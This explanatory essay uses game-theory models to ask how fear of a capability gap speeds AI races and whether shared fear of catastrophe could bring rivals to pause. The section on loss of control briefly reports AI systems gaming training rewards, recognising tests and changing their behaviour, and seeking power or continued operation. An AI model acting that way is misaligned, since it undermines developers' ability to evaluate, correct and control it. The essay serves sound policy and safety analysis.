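# How fear of falling behind speeds up AI races, and whether shared recognition of the danger could slow them

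## The two claims and the ideas behind them

In an AI race, companies or states develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can, and accept less safety work to do so, because each fears that a rival will get ahead. Politicians and commentators often describe competition between the United States and China this way, and between companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The capability gap is the difference between what two rivals' AI systems can do, or how far ahead in time one rival is.

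People make two claims about AI races. The first is that fear of falling behind makes rivals go faster and take less care, which makes a disaster more likely. The second is that rivals would slow down if each saw that its own AI could destroy it along with everybody else. They might pause, which means they stop advancing capabilities for a time, or pace themselves, which means they advance capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Neither claim is obviously true, since fear sometimes makes people very careful, and many people keep up habits they know could kill them. Each claim also depends on several smaller claims, all of which must be true for it to hold.

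### Superintelligence and loss of control

Falling behind in AI worries people more than falling behind in steelmaking would, mostly because of what they expect AI to become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable humans. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Researchers have no agreed definition of superintelligence, but one close to this is the least controversial, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses game theory to study whether self-interest might lead states to stop developing superintelligence.

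The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI systems that are good at AI research would help build better ones, which would be better still at it, and so on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably already an early stage of this process. If the process ran far enough, a small lead could become enormous, and some writers believe that whoever held it could take over the world. Others doubt this because they expect spies to erase any lead quickly, or countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence.

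Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they can no longer correct. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as ASIS International summarises it, treats this as a hypothesised risk in which a system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Developers train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Rewards also shape what a system does without showing developers why it does it, so a system that behaved well in training might behave very differently in use. Rendall and colleagues add that today's leading systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

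An AI could pose this danger without malice or even consciousness, because power, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. Stephen Hawking compared humans to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project, built by an engineer who has nothing against ants. It's uncertain whether a superintelligence would develop goals that conflict with human ones. In a 2023 review of the evidence, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

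In the theory of races, it matters most who would bear the damage. A missile mostly threatens the other side, but Roussel and colleagues treat uncontrolled superintelligence as a public cost because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. A disaster in which one party's AI ruins both its builder and its rivals is a shared catastrophe.

### From fear of a gap to catastrophe

The claim about fear has five links, and there's a way for each of them to break.

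1. A government or company believes that a rival is ahead, or soon will be. (It might believe this wrongly, or fail to notice a gap that exists.)
2. It fears that the rival will use the lead to dominate it. (It might instead expect to buy the winner's AI and do quite well out of it.)
3. It speeds up. (It might give up, open talks, or try to sabotage the leader.)
4. It does less safety work than it would otherwise have done. (A rich enough government could pay for more of both.)
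5. A catastrophe becomes more likely. (If the AI would have been safe anyway, or if the skipped work was useless, little changes.)

The fourth link, that speed reduces safety, is easy to assume without testing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, define acceleration as a faster approach that gives risk mitigation a lower priority. That's a reasonable way to build a model, but it means the model can't be used as evidence for the link. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect the trade-off. A race leaves less time for research on alignment, which is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. It also draws money and staff away from that research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the two sides to do safety research together.

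The trade-off may run the other way for the side in front. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States to compete hard in a widely read series of essays in 2024, argued that a healthy lead leaves room to "cash in" part of it for extra safety work. So a large gap might make the leader safer even while it frightens the side behind. This only helps if the leader chooses to use its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current US administration would.

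The chain can also reinforce itself through the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, and many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, so one side's precautions look like threats to the other. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that big could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended. Similarly, if a country builds powerful AI only to avoid depending on a rival's AI, the rival sees more or less what it would see if the aim were domination, which gives it a reason to speed up too. Jervis thought the dilemma worked most strongly on leaders who don't understand it. They know that their own arms are defensive, assume that everyone else knows it too,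 and take any objection as proof of hostile intent.

Jervis also observed that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the real situation, so a feared gap is enough to start the chain. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compares such fears to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American policymakers feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. Such mistakes are probably even easier to make about AI. Nobody can count capabilities the way they count missiles, and the tests for measuring them are imprecise, so both sides could sincerely believe they are behind.

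Better information might calm a government that wrongly fears its rival is ahead, but it won't calm one that really is behind. In that case, the task is to change what the lagging government expects the leader to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States show credibly that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. Patell and Guest worry that adversaries who perceive a severe enough threat might take extreme preventive action, and they note that this could happen even if AI could never deliver the dominance those adversaries feared.

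### Rival states and rival companies

Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping AI races, among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. A lot of writing on the subject uses a single argument for both the race between Washington and Beijing and the one between OpenAI and Google. But a company that loses can lose its customers and perhaps go out of business, while a state that loses may fear subjugation. A government could also order all the companies in its country to slow down at the same time, so that none of them has to go first, whereas no similar authority exists over states.

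The stakes also depend on whose interests one counts. Roussel and colleagues define the winner's advantage, W, as how much better it is to win the race than to lose it, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all). Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, wrote in Time in May 2023 that for most people it may not matter much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. W can therefore be close to 0 for the public even when it is close to 1 for the people making the decisions.

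The race between companies and the race between states are connected. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how thoroughly large AI companies adopted the language of national security in their submissions to the US government on its AI Action Plan. Once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, the article argues, they have a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. Fear between states then weakens government, the one authority that could slow the race between companies. Companies may also help create that fear. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and trace much of the lobbying behind the race narrative to the American technology industry. They still worry that China would feel compelled to race if the narrative took hold.

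### From seeing the danger to slowing down

The claim about recognition is that if a rival comes to believe its own AI could cause a shared catastrophe, racing will look like a worse bet and the rival will slow down.

The words "its own" matter here because somebody who thinks that only the other side's AI is dangerous has an extra reason to build AI first. Grace compares this to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one of them, who understands that a sprint might break the ice, runs anyway, reasoning that Bob may be about to sprint and would do it less carefully.

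Grace's main point in the same article was that AI differs from a classic arms race. Two countries that pile up weapons may spend a fortune and gain nothing, but either could in principle get ahead and win. With AI, Grace wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing can be the losing move even for someone entirely selfish. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that people may race even when it is against their interest, in reply to the many who doubt this because companies are so plainly racing. The article compares the racers to cities that haul wooden horses through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get the treasure first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that companies and governments are racing is good evidence that they believe it will benefit them, but that belief is rather weak evidence that it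 will.

Two small games show the difference precisely. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. A player who builds weapons loses 1 unit. A player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes all 10 of the other's units. In the table, each cell lists A's result first and B's second, and "race" means build.

| | B pauses | B races |
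|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A races | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B pauses, A gets 9 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −10 by pausing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get −1 when both could have paused and got 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

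Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10 if one or both of them race. A lone racer loses the 1 unit for racing and has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, which averages −1. If both race, each loses 1 for racing and has an even chance of losing another 10, which averages −6. A player who pauses while the other races loses 10 whether the rival wins or the disaster happens.

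| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A races | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. This is a trust game with two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race. Game theorists usually call it a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis retells. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will eat stag together, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing.

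With these payoffs, the chance of disaster, p, determines which game the two sides are playing. Racing alone is worth 9 − 20p, which falls below zero once p passes 45%. Racing when the other side also races is worth −1 − 10p, which becomes worse than pausing only when p passes 90%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45%, a trust game between 45% and 90%, and above 90%, a game in which neither side should race, whatever the other does. Grace acknowledges that the numbers are made up. Human extinction, for example, would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for a research programme.

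A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the threshold from a single ratio. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the trust game begins when the chance of disaster, p, reaches 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a response to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence can't work for AI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because a state can build a nuclear weapon and leave it unused, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. By the post's arithmetic, Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. Roussel and colleagues use a similar quantity in their model, the catastrophe cost C, which measures how bad the disaster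 would be relative to a safe win worth 1. They stress that leaders' decisions depend on the C they perceive.

A high C isn't enough to make the players pause. Suppose A faces the second table and thinks that B will probably pause. If A puts the chance of that at 80%, pausing is worth −2 to A (a 20% chance of losing 10), and so is racing (0.8 × −1 plus 0.2 × −6). A should therefore pause only if it is more than 80% sure that B will. That is a lot of confidence to ask of a rival, even one that accepts a 50% chance of ruin. The worse it is to lose, the more confidence A needs. One reason Jervis gives for a hunter to doubt the others is that they may not understand the situation. The claim therefore depends on shared recognition, meaning that each side believes its own AI could cause a shared catastrophe and knows that the other believes it too. Verification, meaning ways for one party to check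 that another is keeping to an agreement, could also reduce the doubt. Jervis expected inspection to help most when each side is ready to cooperate if the other does.

Recognizing the danger could also backfire. If both sides come to see mutual racing as the worst outcome, even worse than losing, but each would still prefer to race if the other held back, the game becomes what Jervis calls Chicken. The more frightened player then gives way, so each has a reason to look reckless. This can't happen with Grace's numbers, where the danger is the same whether one player races or two, but it could if a close race were far more dangerous than one player racing alone.

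Aschenbrenner has a different objection, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes. He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could win, and that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". If belief in superintelligence raises the perceived value of winning as fast as the perceived harm of disaster, the ratio between them hardly changes, and neither does the threshold. Leaders would then have to become more convinced that disaster is likely, not just that it would be very bad.

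## Models of how a narrow gap leads rivals to cut safety

In Grace's two games, the chance of disaster is fixed, and each player chooses only whether to race. The danger of a real race would depend partly on how careful the racers were, which might depend on how close together they were. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a small model of this idea in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Later researchers have extended the model, and some of its results no longer hold.

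### How careful the leader can afford to be

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4, and everyone faces a 60% chance of disaster.

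The subtraction represents the safety-performance tradeoff, in which resources a developer uses for precautions can't be used to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues assume this tradeoff, as the RAND report does, so their model shows only how much safety rivals would give up if the tradeoff exists.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

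Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them g. Suppose the leader picks safety level s. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the whole gap by being less careful, so its own safety must be just under s − g. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − g to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice when

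s − g > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > g/e.

So the leader can raise its safety to g/e but no further, because above that level the laggard would undercut it. The leader has no reason to go lower, since it is already winning and less safety would only make its AI more dangerous. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and g/e.

With a gap of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. To win, the laggard would then need a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth just under 0.3 to it, slightly less than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it gets by staying behind. With a gap of 0.6 and e = 0.5, g/e is above 1, so the leader takes every precaution and there is no chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster for these and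 other cases.

| Capability gap | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Parity is the most dangerous position because the smallest cut in safety is then enough to win. If enmity (e) is above zero, each team gains by being slightly less careful than the other, whatever level of safety they start from, until neither takes any precautions. Catching up can therefore leave the trailing team worse off. At e = 0.5, a team that is 0.3 behind has an expected payoff of 0.3, but this falls to zero if it draws exactly level. It would have to lead by more than 0.15 to do better than it did when trailing.

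In this model, the leader is the one that builds the dangerous AI, and it cuts safety because it fears being overtaken. Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves room for safety is almost built into the model, since the leader can use its lead only for safety.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' information is correct, but their formulas give a rough idea of what a mistaken fear could do. With a gap of 0.3 and e = 0.5, as before, the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.3, just low enough that it would win if the leader were any more careful. If the leader wrongly believes it is trailing by 0.3, it too will choose 0.3 instead of 0.6. It still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. So when both sides think they are behind, the result can be much worse than if they knew the true gap.

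### When knowing more makes things worse

Correcting a mistake like that would make the race safer, but Armstrong and colleagues find that accurate information can also make a race more dangerous. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and some maximum, and compare races in which teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of beating a single rival. If it cuts safety a little, it raises that chance slightly, but its AI becomes more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. When capabilities range widely, the cut isn't worth making. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams happen to be weak. Once everyone knows everything, the winner is dangerous whenever the two are close, whether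 they are weak or strong. The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, capabilities up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, capabilities up to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on the numbers used in the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing where enmity is low and capability matters little, and more secrecy elsewhere, though they add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Total ignorance may no longer be an option. They thought it described AI research in 2013, when teams knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was, but it fits less well now that companies can try out each other's products.

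The result also depends on Armstrong's rule that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a lottery that favours the higher score. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly the lottery favours it. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins 50% of the time when m is 0, 62% when m is 5 and 73% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the lottery approaches Armstrong's rule.

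More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a given cut in safety improves the odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In an example with e = 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. In less decisive races, states that learn they are far apart become more careful, and this outweighs the harm done when others learn they are close. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. In a simulation of a race with public information, parity is still the worst position, though the danger there falls quickly as luck matters more.

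Whether a government should want its rival to know how far along it is depends partly on how predictable progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily and accepting more risk. This fits their model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so we can't tell whether it took more risk because small leads had become more decisive. If that was the reason, unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress in AI could be dangerous in itself, because it would make small leads look decisive.

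Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, since a losing state may run dangerous tests too. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. A state's precautions slow only that state, but its rival shares the benefit, so each state is less careful. The loser is also often the weaker state, which tends to take more risks anyway. If one state is less concerned about a disaster and cuts corners, the other will be less careful than it would be against a more cautious rival.

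### When safety research buys more speed

The models so far describe a single choice, after which somebody wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many periods. In each period, a state can wait and learn more about the technology, or it can deploy either a powerful version that it understands poorly or a weaker one that it understands better. Waiting reduces the danger but gives the rival time to deploy first.

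Making the technology safer can increase the total risk in this model. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which both states consider too high to deploy it. Researchers then find a fix that lowers the chance to 10%, and one state accepts that risk and deploys the system. The fix worked, but the chance of the system causing a disaster has risen from zero to 10%. Economists call this risk compensation. Teams in *Racing to the precipice* neglect safety work, whereas here the work gets done and a state uses it to deploy something more dangerous than it otherwise would have.

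Once a technology is safe enough, this effect ends and further safety improvements only reduce the risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, probably because bitter rivals would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire while the technology is still quite dangerous and the rivals are on fairly good terms. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduced a web tool built on a related model. The tool led its makers to conclude that technical safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe.

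Stafford and colleagues also find that rivals are sometimes less dangerous when level than when one trails. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will gamble on a risky AI system, and the danger falls if it draws level. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much hope, it holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. They compare this to the end of a footrace, where runners who are neck and neck may not risk cheating and a runner who is far behind gives up, but one who is not quite so far behind may see a shortcut as the only chance of winning.

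In Armstrong's model, the trailing developer never wins, because the leader always cuts its own safety just enough to stay ahead. Whether AI races work this way probably depends on whether a trailing developer could win by deploying a poorly tested system early. If it could, a policy that kept a capable rival slightly behind might be more dangerous than one that let it catch up.

### Imitation and the number of rivals

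*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to simulate a population of developers. They tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, whereas developers in the other models work out the best possible reply to everyone else. Some developers always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. A developer who ignores safety moves faster by a factor of v, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

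When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way, and the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that recklessness destroys the prize. If everyone is reckless, the prize arrives v times sooner but survives only with probability 1 − p. Universal safety is therefore better for the group when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or when p is above 1 − 1/v. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if it earns more than recklessness against an equal mix of safe and reckless opponents. If the prize in a safe race is worth 1, a safe developer averages ½ against another safe one and almost nothing against a reckless one, because it loses. A reckless developer averages v(1 − p) against a safe opponent and half of that against a reckless one. Safety therefore spreads when ½ is more than 1½ × v(1 − p), or when p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

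If ignoring safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, recklessness spreads, and the group is better off for it. Above 78%, safety spreads on its own. Between the two, recklessness takes over even though everyone would do better if all were safe. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed in this middle range but would be pointless or harmful outside it. Copying an opponent's last move sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but developers who do this don't shift the thresholds. In a short race, the reckless side may need only the first move or two to win.

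Safe behaviour tends to dominate in a long race, where developers depend mostly on what they earn along the way. Han and colleagues also find cases where developers are too cautious, because the danger is low and society would gain from faster progress. That finding is less reassuring for superintelligence, because in their basic model a disaster only makes the reckless developer lose its winnings. The short-race results hold when the racers share the losses, but losing a prize is still far less serious than a catastrophe in which everyone could die. Laboratory experiments can test whether people really copy success in the way the model assumes.

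Adding competitors to a short race widens the range in which regulation is needed, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless team, which then wins. Armstrong's formulas mostly give the same result. When teams know nothing, with e = 1 and capabilities up to 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%. But if each team knows only its own capability and capabilities range up to 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely weak.

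The economist Mattias Polborn has reached opposite conclusions in two models about whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. In *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and the most reckless of them determines which levels of risk can last, but each further competitor makes the race less reckless. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more firms mean more danger because splitting a fixed pool of resources among them moves some of it from safety to speed. So there's no general rule that more rivals make a race more dangerous, although most of the models discussed here suggest that they do.

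The 2026 model also complicates proposals to slow AI by restricting computing power or other resources. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster once AGI arrives reverses at a critical number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms can then put more into safety as well as speed. Restricting resources in such a market could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived.

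### How bad it is to lose

The most important assumption in Armstrong's model is e, which measures how bad a team thinks losing would be on a scale where a disaster is 1. At e = 1, losing to a rival whose AI works perfectly is as bad as a disaster, so a laggard will accept almost any risk for a chance of winning. For two teams that have capabilities of up to 1 and know everything about each other, Armstrong's formula gives a 67% chance of disaster if e = 1, 42% if e = 0.5, about 10% if e = 0.1 and about 1% if e = 0.01. Teams with e = 0.01 think a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as losing, so they hardly race.

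Most of the frightening results come from the high end of the enmity scale. Armstrong and colleagues plot their risks for e = 1 and e = 0.5, and the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues uses 0.9. Han and colleagues' model has no enmity, but in a short race, a safe developer who loses ends up with almost nothing, much like a reckless one who has a disaster. This helps explain why their upper threshold is as high as 78%.

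A value of e near 1 might be right for a government that fears permanent subjugation. It is much harder to defend for a company, at least if the disaster is human extinction, because the employees and shareholders of a company that loses the race to AGI would still be alive. Many executives might still behave as if e were close to 1 if they think about bankruptcy much more often than extinction.

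Low enmity (e) doesn't make a race safe in every version. In the simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, risk climbs steeply even at low enmity when small leads are decisive or when the loser's AI is nearly as dangerous as the winner's. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up some of its score, but nobody knows how to make superintelligence completely safe. Teams in that model also can't agree to build nothing. Results can be very different in models where catastrophe is worse than losing and players may hold back.

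Firms may also keep racing when they expect the result to be bad for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are more than the critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. Dziuda explained in the Harris School of Public Policy account that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

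Suppose, hypothetically, that AGI has a 60% chance of ending in disaster whoever builds it. In a disaster, every firm loses 2. If AGI is safe, its builder gains 1 and the others gain nothing. The expected payoff is then −0.8 for the builder and −1.2 for each of the others. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the builder. Seeing the danger clearly doesn't change that, because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of the gain and is still exposed to the disaster.

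Dropping out or slowing down makes more sense if it changes what the others do. In the 2026 model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment must be credible because the firm would be tempted to speed up again once the others had slowed down.

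## Models of when fear of catastrophe outweighs fear of losing

In several later models, unlike in Armstrong's, states can pause and can regard a shared catastrophe as far worse than defeat. How bad a catastrophe has to look before they stop racing depends a lot on what they expect to happen to whoever comes second, and people disagree about that.

### Two thresholds

In a simple example with illustrative numbers, two equally capable states each choose to race or pause. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If both pause, each is equally likely to come out ahead later, so each expects 1 − W/2. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance. If both race, either could win, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 30%. In a catastrophe, each state suffers a loss of C.

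With W = 1, so that the winner takes everything, the payoffs are as follows (A's first, B's second):

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.2C, 0.8 − 0.2C |
| A races | 0.8 − 0.2C, −0.2C | 0.35 − 0.3C, 0.35 − 0.3C |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too once C is above 1.5, but if B races, C must be above 3.5. Below 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both to race. Between 1.5 and 3.5, it is a trust game. If both pause or both race, neither gains by changing alone. Above 3.5, the only equilibrium is for both to pause.

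Since winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, C = 3.5 means that the drop from losing to catastrophe has to be three and a half times as big as the drop from winning to losing. Many people would say that human extinction is easily that bad. But a government that sees conquest as the end of everything it exists to protect might put C close to 0, because it would consider extinction hardly worse than losing.

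Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a case in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. The government also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk to all of humanity to avoid a 20% risk to itself.

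The United States would change that decision and hold back if it became confident enough in China's restraint to put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. It would also hold back if it considered extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as domination, assuming a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of loss of control. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, gave extinction far more weight. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

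### When only one side sees the danger

Now suppose the two states in the example disagree about the danger. W is still 1, but A believes that C is 4 and B believes that it is 1. A pauses whatever B does, and B races whatever A does. B prefers this outcome to a mutual pause, because it values racing alone at 0.6 and a mutual pause at only 0.5. A's restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%, but it also guarantees that B wins if B's AI works.

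If A put C at 3 instead, it would pause if B did, but not alone. Since B is going to race, A would race too. One government can therefore become much more frightened of AI without slowing down.

Two states that agree about the danger may still race. Suppose both put C at 3, but each thinks the other puts it at 1. Each expects the other to race, so both race, and each sees its prediction come true. They run a 30% risk that neither wanted because neither knew what the other believed. A state that put C above 3.5 would pause whatever it expected its rival to do.

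The published models mostly leave this problem out. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks and benefits. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs for later work. Neither model can therefore show what would happen if only Washington or only Beijing became alarmed. Abraham and colleagues still conclude that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows about them, knows that the other knows, and so on.

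In the trust game, a stronger fear of catastrophe can make up for weaker trust. In the example with W = 1, a state that puts C at 2 should pause only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. The threshold falls to 33% at C = 2.5 and 14% at C = 3.

Katzke and Futerman use this kind of reasoning to argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They give mutual restraint a value of 10 to each state and a race a value of 1. If one state breaks the agreement alone, it gets 2 and its partner gets 0. With these payoffs, each state needs to be only about 11% sure that the other will hold back, whereas in Grace's version of the trust game it needed to be more than 80% sure. Both sets of numbers are made up, and the difference comes largely from how much a state loses by being the only one to pause. Katzke and Futerman make that loss small, which is a bit odd given their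 assumption that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military.

### What a lead changes

The example leaves out the capability gap, which is central to the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of that paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion helps that campaign, so the paper's assumptions deserve a close look.

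In the model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or pause. The winner's AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about what a race would add. With the 15% figure, a mutual pause between equal rivals with W = 1 becomes stable at C = 1.6. By the paper's formulas, this threshold would rise to 2.9 if racing carried a 5% risk and fall to 0.6 if the risk were 30%.

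As in Armstrong's model, safety slows a state down. Pausing sets a state back by 0.15 on the scale that measures the gap, so a state that is 0.1 behind moves ahead if it races while the leader pauses. Being ahead doesn't guarantee victory, because the model also includes technological uncertainty, σ. If two states are equally capable and only one pauses, the one that races wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% of the time when σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their equations, so σ works more like luck. σ is the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness.

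The model has four possible outcomes: both states race, both pause, they face a trust game, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The table shows when each occurs for W = 1 and σ = 0.1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Capability gap | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | Trust game | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | Trust game | C above 4.3 |
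| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Leader pauses, laggard races | C above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.2, the leader will probably win even if it is careful, so a little fear is enough to make it pause. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the outcome where the leader pauses and the laggard races "Subversion".

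A lead of this size makes the leader easier to persuade to pause and the laggard harder to persuade. This complicates Armstrong's finding that parity is the most dangerous position, because parity also seems to make an agreement easier to reach. Equal rivals can settle on a mutual pause once C reaches 1.6, while a laggard that is 0.1 behind won't join one until C reaches 2.8. But without an agreement, equal rivals who are already racing can stay stuck in the race until C reaches 8.9.

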